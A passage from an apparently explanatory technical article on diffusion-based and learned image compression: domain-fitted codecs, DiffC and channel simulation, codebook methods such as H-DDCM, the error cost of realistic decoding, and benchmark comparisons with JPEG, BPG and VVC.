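However, recognition accuracy is a different goal from low distortion. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, built a codec that makes portraits small enough to fit in a printed barcode. At 512 bytes per portrait, or 0.33 bpp, recognition software failed to match 1.8% of the decoded faces to another picture of the same person. The rate was 2.9% for JPEG AI, a learned general-purpose image codec. But the face codec had a lower PSNR, 28.6 dB against 33.3 dB for JPEG AI. It was trained to preserve identity as well as to stay close to the original, so its lower failure rate comes partly from that objective and not only from being fitted to faces.

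The largest reported gains are for satellite images. Costa Watanabe and colleagues trained codecs on views of 244,000 locations, each recorded in 12 bands of visible and infrared light. Their codecs needed between a tenth and a third as many bits as classical codecs at equal quality. But the classical codecs coded each band as a separate greyscale picture, so they repeatedly stored information that the bands share. The study did not include a comparison with a general learned codec that handled all the bands, which would have shown how much of the gain came from fitting the model to satellite images.

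The amount of training data also matters. Mollière, Liesenhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Learned Image Compression for Earth Observation* that a learned codec clearly beat JPEG 2000 on large sets of multi-band satellite images. JPEG 2000 remained competitive on smaller sets of single-band thermal images, which they attribute partly to the shortage of data.

*Learned Image Compression and Restoration for Digital Pathology* (2025) reports a codec for tissue slides that needs 23% fewer bits than VVC but only about 3% fewer than MLIC++, a learned codec not designed for pathology. Most of the saving over VVC therefore doesn't require a codec designed for slides.

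Fine-tuning can also adapt part of a diffusion system. *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) describes fine-tuning the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder on pathology slides. The decoded slides then had a similarity of 0.932 to the originals, measured using a network that analyses pathology images, compared with 0.904 for JPEG at a similar compression ratio. However, this measure favours the adapted decoder, because the fine-tuning directly optimised similarity under a network of this kind.

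### Losses outside the collection

The model fitted to passport photos used more extra bits on ordinary pictures than it saved on passport photos, and real codecs can behave the same way. Katakol and colleagues found that, compared with a codec trained on both street scenes and faces, a codec trained only on street scenes needed 84% more bits for faces, and JPEG 2000 needed 38% more. Fine-tuning a face codec on street scenes increased the bits it needed for faces by 96%. The fine-tuned decoder also turned existing face files into a collage of random patches, because fine-tuning had changed the meaning of the stored numbers.

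Freezing the original weights and adding a separate set for the new collection prevented the losses, but increased the number of weights by up to 55%. A marker in each file indicates which version to use, like the extra bit for choosing between the two passport models.

Stronger codecs have the same weakness. In *Few-Shot Domain Adaptation for Learned Image Compression*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four that match or beat VVC on ordinary photographs. Most fell behind VVC on pixel art, screenshots, lunar craters, video games and tissue slides because of how they arrange the latent. Its channels act somewhat like the wave patterns in JPEG. A few channels hold most of the information in a photograph, and the rest hold almost none. The codecs learn to give near-zero values in those other channels high probabilities, so these values take very few bits. Pixel art and screenshots have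 more information in those channels, so the codec has to code many values to which it gives low probabilities, which takes more bits.

Fine-tuning on just 25 images of the new kind reduced file sizes by an average of 11% to 25%, depending on the codec. The test images were not among those 25, so the saving came from regularities in the collection, not memorisation. Small additional layers, with less than 2% as many weights as the codec, worked about as well and brought the codecs roughly level with VVC on everything except pixel art. *Domain Adaptation for Learned Image Compression with Supervised Adapters* (2024) reports smaller savings from a similar method, 5% on comics and 10% on sketches, with no loss on ordinary photographs.

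Another option is to leave the model unchanged and adjust each image's latent by repeated optimisation before storing it. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) describes this as a way to recover some of the performance lost on illustrations and screenshots. The optimisation slows encoding but does not change the decoder.

With a diffusion decoder, the damage can appear as false content instead of a larger file. *Fast Training-free Perceptual Image Compression* (2025) shows a photograph of a little boy in a bedroom, decoded using a diffusion model trained on bedrooms. The decoder turned the boy into a piece of furniture. Such an error can look plausible, like the crisp wrong digits in the Xerox scans.

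### Image size and models trained on the web

Collections can differ in image size as well as subject. The same eye might be 20 pixels wide in one collection and 40 in another, and edge sharpness changes with scale. A model's probabilities for nearby pixels or latent values depend on that scale.

Vonderfecht and Liu (2025), in *Lossy Compression with Pretrained Diffusion Models*, used DiffC with two versions of Stable Diffusion and found that each generally did better than the other on images close in size to those it had trained on. Version 2.1 had trained on images from 512 by 768 to 768 by 768 pixels, and the later SDXL on images of around 1,024 by 1,024. Version 2.1 did better on the Kodak photographs, which fall within its range of sizes. SDXL did better on larger photographs from the DIV2K set, except that version 2.1 had the higher PSNR there, which Vonderfecht and Liu could not explain.

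SDXL did worse on Kodak even though it has almost three times as many weights and a more accurate autoencoder, so the mismatch in image size is a plausible explanation. Vonderfecht and Liu also report that performance falls quickly at image sizes outside the training range. However, the two models differ in more than image size, so this comparison is not a controlled test.

Diffusion models trained on billions of varied web images cover a much broader range of subjects than any codec trained on faces or satellite images. A pattern that is common across such a collection is usually common in natural images generally, so the collection's regularities differ little from the general ones. When such a model compresses an ordinary new photograph, most of its saving must come from these general regularities. They include the usual shapes of faces and the way shadows fall, which go far beyond the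 smoothness that JPEG relies on.

If so, broad models of similar quality should compress ordinary photographs about equally well. Vonderfecht and Liu found only modest differences. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 performed similarly on Kodak, as did SDXL and Flux on DIV2K, although Flux has 12 billion weights and SDXL 2.6 billion. They speculate that larger models may be approaching the code length that the true distribution of images would give, leaving less to gain from further training. Models are more likely to be near that limit for everyday photographs than for tissue slides or lunar craters, which are rare on the web.

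## How a diffusion model is turned into a lossy codec

A diffusion model by itself generates random pictures. To compress a particular photograph, a codec must send enough information for the model to produce a close match. Researchers have done this in two main ways. DiffC sends a noisy version of the photograph, and the receiver uses the model to remove the noise. Conditional diffusion codecs send a compact summary, and the receiver uses the model to generate a picture that fits it.

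### Steering the denoising

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same diffusion model, random number generator and seed. Both can generate the same picture of pure noise, x₁₀₀₀, so Ana doesn't have to send it. If Ben ran the reverse process alone, he would get a random picture. Ho and colleagues described how Ana can steer the process towards her photograph x₀.

At each step, both of them have the noisy picture xₜ. The model gives them a Gaussian distribution p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) for the slightly cleaner picture xₜ₋₁. Ana also knows x₀, so she can calculate a more accurate distribution, q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, x₀), which covers only the slightly cleaner versions of her own photograph. She draws xₜ₋₁ from q and sends it to Ben by channel simulation, a method explained below. This takes about

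KL(q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, x₀) ‖ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)) bits

Both now have the same xₜ₋₁, and they repeat the procedure for the next step.

The centre of q is a weighted average of xₜ and x₀. The centre of p is the same average with the model's estimate x̂₀ in place of x₀. If the two distributions also have the same spread, the cost of the step depends only on how far off the estimate is:

bits = (γₜ₋₁ − γₜ) ‖x₀ − x̂₀‖² / (2 ln 2)

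Here γₜ = aₜ² / sₜ² is the signal-to-noise ratio, and ‖x₀ − x̂₀‖² is the squared error summed over all the values in the photograph. If the model predicted the photograph perfectly, the step would take no bits, because Ana only has to send corrections to the model's predictions.

After the last step she can also send the exact pixel values, using the model's probabilities for them given x₁. The average length of the whole file is then

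L = KL(q(x₁₀₀₀ | x₀) ‖ p(x₁₀₀₀)) + Σ KL(q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, x₀) ‖ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)) − log₂ p(x₀ | x₁)

with each term averaged over photographs and noise. This is exactly the bound on code length from which Ho and colleagues derived their training objective. The first term is there because x₁₀₀₀ still contains a faint trace of the photograph. It is negligible, about 0.03 bits for an entire CIFAR-10 image.

For lossy compression, Ana stops early and leaves out the remaining terms. Ben then has a noisy version of her photograph, and the model removes the rest of the noise without further information. The earlier she stops, the shorter the file and the more detail the model must fill in. One model therefore works for every file size, and Ben can show a rough preview while the rest of the file is still arriving.

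Most image generators train on a simplified form of the bound that gives less weight to the steps with little noise. This matters less for lossy compression than for exact reproduction, because a short file omits those steps.

### Better denoising means fewer bits

The cost of each step is proportional to the squared error of the model's estimate, so the length of the file depends on how well the model removes noise. For a perfect model, the exact connection is a theorem of information theory called the I-MMSE relation:

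dI(X; X_γ) / dγ = mmse(γ) / (2 ln 2)

X_γ is the noisy picture at signal-to-noise ratio γ, and mmse(γ) is the lowest average squared error that any denoiser can achieve on it. Adding up the right-hand side from pure noise to the point where Ana stops gives the mutual information I(X; X_γ), which is the lowest possible average message length for sending a picture with that much noise.

A real model makes larger errors. Kimishima and Zhou (2026), in *Flux as a Codec*, show that with many small steps the average cost is

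C = I(X; X_γ) + (1 / (2 ln 2)) ∫ E‖x̂_model − x̂_best‖² dγ

where x̂_best is the estimate of the best possible denoiser. The second term is the mismatch cost, expressed as denoising error. For a model trained on passport photos, this term is small on a new passport photo, because the model can guess the grey wall and the position of the eyes through heavy noise.

The two irises from the previous section have a correlation of 0.95. At γ = 100, sending noisy versions of both takes 6.66 bits if the denoiser treats them separately, but 5.10 bits if it uses each iris to help estimate the other. The saving is 1.56 bits, and it approaches the earlier figure of 1.68 bits as the noise falls further.

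The noise schedule does not affect the ideal number of bits, only how they are spread over the steps. The image generator Flux, for example, was trained on pictures mixed with noise along a straight line, (1 − t)x₀ + tε, rather than by Ho and colleagues' formula. Kimishima and Zhou point out that the two kinds of noisy picture carry the same information at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

### Sending a random sample in few bits

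If Ana wrote out the numbers in xₜ₋₁ directly, the file would be larger than the original photograph, because noise is incompressible. But any random draw from q will do for Ben, and channel simulation takes advantage of this.

Suppose Ana only has to send Ben one number. Ben's distribution p is uniform between 0 and 8, and Ana's distribution q is uniform between 5.2 and 6.2, so the KL divergence is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Both use their shared random number generator to produce the same list of candidates from p. Ana finds the first candidate between 5.2 and 6.2 and sends its position in the list. Ben looks up that position and gets a random draw from q. The position is 8 on average, and the best code for it takes 4.35 bits on average, somewhat more than the KL divergence.

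*Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (Theis, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), the paper that named DiffC, describes a method that scores each candidate, because Gaussian distributions have no sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable candidates. For each candidate z, the encoder adds a random waiting time to a running total. The candidate's score is that total multiplied by p(z)/q(z), and the encoder selects the candidate with the lowest score. Candidates score low if they come early in the list or are much more probable under q than under p. The encoder stops when no later candidate could score lower, and the selected candidate is an exact draw from q.

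If D is the KL divergence in bits, the average cost is at most

D + log₂(D + 1) + 5 bits

Yang and Mandt give a slightly tighter bound, D + log₂(D + 2) + 3. With either bound, the overhead is negligible when D is large. The difficulty is computing time, because the encoder has to examine around 2^D candidates.

A 512 by 768 pixel image compressed to 0.0123 bits per pixel takes up about 4,800 bits, or 600 bytes. Sending all of it as a single sample would add at most 17 bits of overhead, but the encoder would have to search through about 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ candidates, a number with 1,445 digits.

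Theis and colleagues therefore estimated file sizes without building a complete codec. Vonderfecht and Liu built the first one by sending the information in chunks of about 16 bits. Each chunk requires a search through roughly 65,000 candidates. Ignoring overhead, the 600-byte file consists of 300 chunks, so the encoder searches about 20 million candidates in total, which a graphics processor can do quickly.

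Denoising steps carry different amounts of information, so they have to be fitted to 16-bit chunks. A step may carry only 0.25 bits near the start, when the picture is almost pure noise, and thousands of bits near the end. Vonderfecht and Liu skip steps at the start, for example by going directly from x₁₀₀₀ to x₉₉₀. At the end, they randomly split the picture's values into groups and send each group separately, which works because the noise in each value is independent of the noise in the others.

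Encoding in chunks brings back the overhead. The first bound guarantees only that a chunk with 16 bits of information will take at most about 25 bits to encode, and at that rate the 600-byte file would hold 192 chunks. The actual overhead is lower. Vonderfecht and Liu needed less than 30% more bits than an ideal method would for the same PSNR.

Skipping steps also means that the model updates its estimate less often, so Ana has to send more bits to correct errors that a fresher estimate would have avoided. Vonderfecht and Liu calculated how many bits every possible jump between noise levels takes on a set of test images, then used a shortest-path algorithm to find the sequence that takes the fewest bits in total. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, that sequence had 163 steps, though one with 54 steps was nearly as good.

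The encoder and decoder must also agree in advance on how many bits each step carries, although this number varies from image to image. Vonderfecht and Liu hard-coded the average values into the codec and found that this made little difference.

### From the noisy picture to the finished one

Once Ben has the noisy picture, he can finish it in several ways. Random reconstruction, also called ancestral sampling, continues the ordinary reverse process and adds a little fresh noise at every step. Flow-based reconstruction adds no fresh noise and makes only half the learned correction at each step. For a perfect model, both methods produce the same distribution of pictures, so both are perfectly realistic. He can also use the model's one-step estimate, the blurry average described earlier.

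Theis and colleagues worked out the error of random and flow-based reconstruction for a single Gaussian value with variance 1. The table gives mean squared errors from their formulas at three noise levels, along with the error of the one-step average.

| Noise variance s² | Bits | One-step average | Flow-based | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 1.37 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
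| 0.1 | 1.66 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In this example the noisy value already has the right distribution, so the flow does not change it. Random reconstruction shrinks it and adds fresh noise, which increases the error without making the result more realistic. The one-step average always has the lowest error, but its values vary too little. At s² = 0.9 their variance is 0.1 instead of 1, which would appear as blur in a picture.

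With little noise, flow-based reconstruction has half the squared error of random reconstruction, a gain of 3 dB in PSNR at the same file size. Theis and colleagues proved that this holds for any distribution with a smooth density if the model is perfect and the noise approaches zero. With a real model and images of 64 by 64 pixels, they measured a gain of about 2.4 dB at high bit rates.

At very low rates the gain in decibels is smaller, but the first few bits still reduce the error more with deterministic reconstruction than with random reconstruction. Kimishima and Zhou show that, under certain assumptions, a small number of bits R reduces the error in proportion to √R with a deterministic method and in proportion to R with random reconstruction. In the top row of the table, 0.08 bits reduce the error from 2 to 1.37 with the flow and to 1.80 with random reconstruction.

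The one-step average was less useful in practice than in theory. Vonderfecht and Liu found that it did worse than the flow on almost every measure of distortion. Their codec works on latents, and the average latent doesn't necessarily decode to the average picture.

### Cheaper ways to send the noise

The search through candidates is slow because the noise is Gaussian. With uniform noise, a much older technique called dithered quantisation makes the search unnecessary. Suppose Ana wants to send the value 3.37, and the shared generator gives both of them the random number 0.2. She adds it to get 3.57, rounds to 4 and sends the 4. Ben subtracts 0.2 and gets 3.8. If the shared number had been −0.4, she would have sent 3 and he would have got 3.4. Over many random numbers, Ben receives the original value plus noise that is uniform between −½ and ½, whatever the original value was.

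UQDM, which Yang and Mandt describe in their review, builds a diffusion model around this technique. Each step uses uniform noise with the same mean and variance as the Gaussian noise it replaces. The computing time no longer grows exponentially with the number of bits, and the logarithmic overhead disappears. But UQDM needs a specially trained model, so it can't use an existing image generator. Unlike with Gaussian diffusion, adding steps doesn't reliably make the files smaller.

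DDCM keeps the existing model and changes which noise the reverse process adds. For each step, Ana and Ben use their shared seed to generate a codebook of, say, 4,096 noise pictures. Ana compares her photograph with the model's current estimate and picks the noise picture that best matches the difference. She sends its number, which takes 12 bits, and they both add that noise. Over many steps, the chosen noise moves the result towards her photograph.

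One noise picture corrects only a small part of the difference, so DDCM needs many steps. A later version, Turbo-DDCM, adds up several noise pictures at each step, some with reversed signs. Their order doesn't matter, so choosing 10 out of 4,096 takes 99 bits, and the signs take another 10. *H-DDCM* (Ronai, Kulikov and Michaeli, 2026) reports that combining pictures this way removes more than 90% of the denoising steps.

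Larger models make the codebook itself a problem. A latent with 262,144 values needs as many noise pictures to cover every possible direction. That makes 69 billion numbers, or 128 GiB at two bytes each, which is the size Ronai and colleagues give for Flux. Their method, H-DDCM, replaces the random noise pictures with Hadamard patterns, which contain only plus and minus signs. For four values the patterns are:

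+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +

Any two patterns agree in exactly half of their positions, so no pattern duplicates information in another. A fast algorithm can compare the difference picture with all 262,144 patterns in about 5 million additions and subtractions, without storing the patterns. The codec also uses the shared seed to flip the signs at random positions, so that the patterns differ at each step.

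Part of the theory behind DiffC does not apply to these codebook methods. Ana picks the noise that best suits her photograph, so it is no longer a random Gaussian draw, and the training bound no longer gives the file size. Instead, the number of steps and the codebook size determine the file size. A model that predicts a photograph better therefore makes the decoded picture more accurate without changing the file size.

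Another approach is to reduce the number of denoising steps. *Few-step Generative Models as Lossy Compression* (Kimishima and Zhou, 2026) adapts three kinds of model designed to generate pictures quickly. Rectified Flow learns nearly straight paths from noise to pictures, MeanFlow learns the average direction over a long stretch of the path, and a Consistency Trajectory Model (CTM) learns to jump between any two noise levels. The CTM codec needed one step to turn the received noisy picture into a finished one, compared with 50 for the paper's version of DiffC. On CIFAR-10, this cut the time to decode an image from 48 seconds to less than one. Encoding was no faster, because the codec still sent the noisy picture by channel simulation in 20 steps.

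Channel simulation needs two distributions, q and p, which Rectified Flow, MeanFlow and CTM weren't built to provide. Kimishima and Zhou derived them for Rectified Flow and MeanFlow by converting the learned directions into estimates of the noise. For CTM, they had to assume the distributions were Gaussian, and finding the exact number of bits needed under that assumption is still an open problem.

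### Sending a summary instead

Conditional diffusion codecs grew out of learned transform coding, the standard design for neural image codecs. It follows the same plan as JPEG but learns each part from a collection of images. An analysis network takes the place of the DCT and turns the image into a latent y. The encoder rounds the latent to whole numbers ŷ and stores them using probabilities from another network, the entropy model. A synthesis network turns ŷ back into an image. Training adjusts all these networks together to minimise the average of

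−log₂ p(ŷ) + λ ‖x − x̂‖²

The first term is the file size and the second is the distortion, weighted by a constant λ. A larger λ gives larger files and more accurate images. Each value of λ normally requires a separately trained codec, but one DiffC model covers all bit rates.

Rounding makes training difficult because a small change in y usually leaves the rounded value the same, which gives no information about which small changes would help. The usual solution is to add uniform noise between −½ and ½ during training instead of rounding. Dithered quantisation produces the same noise, so a codec that uses dithering to compress real images behaves as it did in training.

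At low bit rates, a synthesis network trained on squared error produces blurry images. Yang and Mandt's CDC, one of the earliest diffusion codecs of this kind, replaces this network with a conditional diffusion model. The denoising network receives the rounded latent as an extra input at every step. The decoder starts from random noise and runs the reverse process, and the latent guides each estimate towards the original. Training minimises the file size plus the denoising error, so it favours latents that carry information the denoiser could not otherwise predict.

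HFD separates the two tasks. An ordinary learned codec, trained to minimize squared error, first produces a blurry image. A conditional diffusion model, trained on pairs of blurry and original images, then adds detail. Ben can preview the blurry version almost immediately. Yang and Mandt report that HFD did better than CDC, although CDC's parts were trained together.

PerCo uses a latent diffusion model already trained to generate images from text. Each compressed file contains a short caption and a coarse grid of codes describing the latent. The caption might specify a brown dog on a beach, while the grid indicates where the dog and the waterline are. PerCo fine-tunes the diffusion model to use both and leaves the autoencoder unchanged. When an earlier codec, Text+Sketch, sent only a caption, its pictures contained the right objects but in the wrong positions, so at higher rates it also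 sent an outline drawing.

Captions may not be the best use of bits, even as a supplement. When Vonderfecht and Liu added captions to DiffC, Stable Diffusion did better if they spent the same bits on the noisy picture instead. Captions did not reduce distortion with SDXL or Flux either, though they made the pictures look better at low rates.

Relic and colleagues built a codec that uses a diffusion model without sending a separate summary. According to Yang and Mandt, the codec rounds the latent of an existing generator and treats the rounding error as diffusion noise. Coarser rounding corresponds to a higher noise level, which a small network estimates. The generator then removes the error as it would ordinary noise.

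Most of these decoders run a large network many times for each image. StableCodec and a similar codec, OSCAR, run the diffusion model only once. They apply learned transform coding to the latent and use the model's one-step estimate in place of the full reverse process. To produce sharp detail at low rates, a one-step decoder needs training that rewards realism as well as low squared error.

In DiffC, the diffusion model's predictions determine how many bits Ana has to send. In a conditional codec, the entropy model determines the file size, and the diffusion model saves bits by letting the decoder work from a shorter summary. If the decoder has learned from passport photos that the wall is always grey, the summary can leave the wall out.

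### Why realism doubles the error

In the earlier gravel example, drawing stones at random gave twice the squared error of a smooth grey patch. The same doubling occurs with any codec that is perfectly realistic and uses no shared random numbers.

Let X be the original and let M be the average of all the originals that would produce the same file. Ben's decoder outputs X̂, which may involve random choices of its own. Once the file is fixed, those choices have nothing to do with which original Ana had, so the average errors add:

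E‖X − X̂‖² = E‖X − M‖² + E‖X̂ − M‖²

The first term is the lowest error possible with that file. If the decoder draws X̂ at random from the originals that fit the file, each in proportion to its probability, X̂ varies around M exactly as X does. The two terms are then equal, so the total error is twice the lowest possible.

A cleverer decoder cannot avoid this. Yang and Mandt explain that, with the best encoder for a given file size, the distribution of averages M differs from the distribution of real images by exactly the first term. The decoder therefore has to change M by at least that much, on average, to make its output realistic. Partial realism costs less. If D is the minimum error and g is the remaining distance between the two distributions, the lowest achievable error is

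D + (√D − g)²

for g between 0 and √D. Blending the average and the realistic picture in equal parts halves the distance and raises the error by only 25%, or about 1 dB.

Shared random numbers can reduce this penalty. If Ana has the random numbers that Ben's decoder will use to draw the stones, she can calculate several arrangements it might draw and send the index of the one closest to her photograph. The detail still looks real, but it is no longer independent of the original. DiffC selects among shared candidates in this way.

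In the table above, flow-based reconstruction at s² = 0.1 has almost the same error as the one-step average, and its output has the right distribution. Random reconstruction has twice the error, because Ben adds new noise that Ana couldn't take into account. A codec therefore also needs a suitable way of finishing the picture to benefit from shared randomness. Yang and Mandt caution that researchers have demonstrated the advantage theoretically in only a few cases, and it is unclear how general it is.

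### Plausible but false detail

A realistic decoder has to show something definite even where the file doesn't determine the content. Suppose that, given the file, a digit on a sign is a 6 with probability 0.7 and an 8 with probability 0.3. A decoder that always shows the more likely digit is wrong 30% of the time. A perfectly realistic decoder without shared randomness shows a 6 in 70% of cases and an 8 in 30%, independently of the real digit, and is wrong 42% of the time. A realism measure such as FID would not detect these errors, because the digits are always sharp and appear with the right frequencies across many pictures.

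The smaller the file, the more of the picture is uncertain in this way. The reverse process determines large shapes first, so the model has to fill in only fine texture when the DiffC file is long, but also the objects when it is very short. At low bit rates in Kimishima and Zhou's tests of few-step models, codecs based on CTM and MeanFlow produced natural-looking scenes, such as a red car or a sitting dog, that did not look like the originals. UQDM's grey images were less attractive but obviously incomplete.

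The decoder fills in missing detail based on its training images. In an extreme case, a model trained on bedrooms turned a boy into furniture, but a decoder trained on varied photographs is also more likely to produce common content than rare content. An unusual scar or a misspelt shop sign is therefore at particular risk of being replaced with something more common when the file is too short to specify it.

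Codecs can use extra bits for the parts of a picture that matter. Yang and Mandt list edge maps, colour maps and maps of the regions that viewers are most likely to look at. Ben can also check a picture by running a random reconstruction several times from the same file. Details that change between runs came from the model, but those that stay the same may also be wrong, because the model may produce the same error every time.

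## How diffusion codecs compare with JPEG, BPG and VVC

In 2020, Ho and colleagues estimated that a diffusion model needed 1.78 bits per dimension for the visible content of a CIFAR-10 image and 1.97 for invisible detail. This suggested that diffusion models could compress well, but the estimate did not include a comparison with JPEG. The 1.78 figure equals 5.34 bits per pixel (bpp), more than a hundred times the rate of some recent diffusion codecs. Later researchers tested diffusion codecs directly against classical ones. Which codec performs better depends on the bit rate, the image size and the measure of quality.

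### Tests on very small images

Theis and colleagues compared DiffC with BPG and HiFiC on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. HiFiC is a learned codec that uses adversarial training to produce realistic detail. A second network learns to tell decoded images from real ones, and the decoder learns to produce images that are harder to tell apart. DiffC with flow-based reconstruction had a much better FID than HiFiC, and random reconstruction did only slightly worse than flow-based reconstruction. The pictures still looked good at about 0.2 bpp, roughly 100 bytes per image.

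DiffC also had a higher PSNR than both BPG and HiFiC. This is more surprising, because BPG is strong on PSNR and realistic output normally lowers it.

However, the conditions favoured diffusion. Theis and colleagues estimated DiffC's file sizes instead of producing files, and they used a model with 1,000 denoising steps, which they called impractical. The model had trained on other ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size, so it could use patterns in that collection, such as how edges look after shrinking. BPG, like FLIF in the earlier lossless tests, was at a disadvantage on tiny images. The experiment shows how much a well-fitted probability model could reduce file sizes if computing time were not a constraint.

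JPEG rounds the high-frequency components of an image more coarsely than the low-frequency ones, while DiffC adds the same amount of noise to all of them. Equal noise has a similar effect because weak components, which are mostly high-frequency, take almost no bits to send. A component whose variance is 100 times that of the noise takes ½ log₂(101) = 3.33 bits, while one whose variance is a hundredth that of the noise takes only 0.007 bits. Theis and colleagues checked this on a Gaussian distribution fitted to 16 by 16 patches of ImageNet images, and found equal noise nearly as good as the best possible noise for each component.

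Yang, Will and Mandt (2024), in *Progressive Compression with Universally Quantized Diffusion Models*, tested UQDM, the codec with uniform noise, whose real files were within 3% of the theoretical size. On CIFAR-10, UQDM beat JPEG and JPEG 2000 on both PSNR and FID at every bit rate. Compared with BPG, it had lower PSNR and equal FID at low bit rates, and higher PSNR at high bit rates.

Theory might suggest that a diffusion codec with worse PSNR should gain in realism, but at low rates UQDM had worse PSNR and only equal FID. One reason is that it used only about four denoising steps. Its model also didn't fully match the true distribution of images, so its random reconstructions looked grainy and its one-step estimates looked blurry.

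On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, Yang and colleagues again found UQDM better than JPEG and JPEG 2000. As the bit rate rose, BPG's quality levelled off while UQDM's kept improving, until UQDM had the best results of all the codecs they compared. UQDM works on pixels, not latents, and can keep refining an image until the copy is exact.

File headers complicate comparisons on small images. A 100-byte header adds 0.78 bpp to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.2 bpp to a 64 by 64 image, but only 0.002 bpp to a 768 by 512 photograph. Theis and colleagues left the header out when they showed JPEG examples, which is fairer to JPEG. Counting the header on thumbnails could make a classical codec look much worse than it would on an ordinary photograph.

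### Full-size photographs and the autoencoder's limit

Vonderfecht and Liu extended DiffC to ordinary photographs by using Stable Diffusion and Flux, which work on latents. They tested it on the 24 Kodak photographs and on larger ones from DIV2K. They compared it with HiFiC, MS-ILLM (another codec with adversarial training), and two conditional diffusion codecs, PerCo and DiffEIC. DiffC had lower distortion than PerCo and DiffEIC, and better perceptual quality than HiFiC and MS-ILLM. It therefore offered a new compromise between accuracy and realism, without training for compression.

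Vonderfecht and Liu showed VVC only in sample pictures, so we cannot tell from their quality curves where it would overtake DiffC. The accuracy of the autoencoders gives some indication. Even if the latent arrives perfectly, the decoded Kodak photographs differ from the originals by the following amounts.

| Model | Average PSNR | Approximate typical error, scale 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | 25.7 dB | 13 |
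| SDXL | 28.8 dB | 9 |
| Flux | 32.4 dB | 6 |

Vonderfecht and Liu conclude that Stable Diffusion is mainly useful at very low bit rates, where even the best codecs stay below about 25 dB. With Flux, DiffC remained competitive with HiFiC up to 0.46 bpp.

Classical codecs have no such ceiling, so at ordinary file sizes they reproduce pixels clearly more accurately than most latent diffusion codecs. The thumbnail results are consistent with this because the diffusion models in those tests worked directly on pixels.

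PSNR is also a poor predictor of how people rate images. Vonderfecht and Liu compared several measures with human ratings of restored images, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. PSNR scored 0.41, and LPIPS, which compares two images through the internal values of a trained recognition network, scored 0.58. The plain distance between two images' Flux latents scored 0.66, the highest of those tested, although the autoencoder was not trained to predict human ratings. A lead in PSNR matters more when people will measure or enlarge the picture than when they will only glance at it.

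### Below a tenth of a bit per pixel

Most diffusion codecs from 2026 aim at files far smaller than ordinary JPEGs. In *CADC*, Sheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compressed Kodak photographs to about 0.0076 bits per pixel (bpp), or about 370 bytes each. One use they give is satellite messaging from phones, where packets may be limited to, for example, 450 bytes. JPEG cannot make a file this small at full resolution. With the standard's example tables, it uses at least 0.09 bpp for brightness, or about 4,600 bytes for a Kodak photograph. Shrinking the photograph before using JPEG would reduce the file size but lose all fine detail.

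CADC runs a version of Stable Diffusion once per image. It rounds the latent more coarsely where the picture has complex texture, so the model generates more of the texture there and preserves more of the transmitted structure in smooth areas. The decoder also makes a rough picture from the latent and gives the diffusion model a caption of it, written by a captioning network. This caption takes no bits, unlike the captions that Vonderfecht and Liu found not worth sending. These features, together with a training change that concentrates information in the part of the latent the model uses most, saved 6.8% of the bits at equal LPIPS.

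Sheng and colleagues also asked 25 people which decoded version of a Kodak photograph was most consistent with the original. They chose CADC in 58.5% of 600 trials, StableCodec in 29.0% and DLF, a codec that sends codebook entries, in 12.5%. All three used between 0.0072 and 0.0079 bpp. This is better evidence than an automatic score, but the participants were not shown a VVC version and could not reject all three as inaccurate.

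*Preserve to Compress* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) addresses the autoencoder's limit. A latent with few channels makes generation easier to learn, but the encoder discards details of the photograph before the codec selects what to store. The paper's codec, PICS, widens both the latent that the encoder produces and the one that the image decoder receives. A diffusion model that runs many times takes its own output as its next input, so the two must have the same format. PICS runs the model only once, so the output can be wider than the input and go straight to the image decoder.

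PICS needed 52.6% fewer bits than StableCodec at equal LPIPS and 39.6% fewer at equal DISTS, a similar measure that is more tolerant of small changes in texture. Both figures are averages over the Kodak, DIV2K and CLIC 2020 image sets. Gains this large suggest that much of the data earlier codecs sent was unnecessary and resulted from the latent format they inherited.

*CoD-Lite* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) avoids latents of this kind by training a small diffusion model to produce pixels directly, guided by a compressed summary. Its versions together cover rates from 0.0039 to 0.5 bpp, while the paper reports that most earlier diffusion codecs operate below 0.15 bpp. On Kodak, CoD-Lite needed about 85% fewer bits than MS-ILLM for a similar FID. At 0.0312 bpp, about one kilobyte for a 512 by 512 picture, its FID was 31.5, and a larger version reached 28.0.

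Pre-training on image generation helps a codec less when its network is small. In a separate test at 0.0156 bpp, Jia and colleagues first trained a diffusion model to generate ImageNet pictures and then turned it into a codec. This pre-training lowered the codec's FID from 23.7 to 15.4 for a model with 700 million weights, but by only 2.0 for one with 34 million. The small model did better when it was pre-trained to rebuild pictures from compressed summaries. They argue that a small network cannot learn the whole distribution of images, but can learn to fill in detail once the summary has fixed the layout.

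Of the 2026 studies, the one on H-DDCM makes the most direct comparison with classical codecs. Ronai et al. included BPG in their tests on photographs, but their conclusions from those tests concern other diffusion codecs. H-DDCM closely matched DiffC on both PSNR and FID, and its main advantage was speed. Sheng et al. and Jia et al. compared their codecs only with other learned ones.

On two standard sets of video clips at 832 by 480 pixels, HEVC and VVC had higher PSNR than a version of H-DDCM but substantially worse scores on two perceptual measures, one for general visual quality and one for natural motion. The theory of realism predicts this pattern. The test was fairly demanding for H-DDCM because both classical codecs could save bits by predicting frames from each other.

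The evidence favours diffusion for producing realistic pictures at very low bit rates, but it does not show how many bits diffusion saves over VVC. The savings of 52.6% over StableCodec and 85% over MS-ILLM depend on how good those codecs are. Percentages from different papers also cannot be combined, because they are based on different measures and test images.

### Encoding and decoding times

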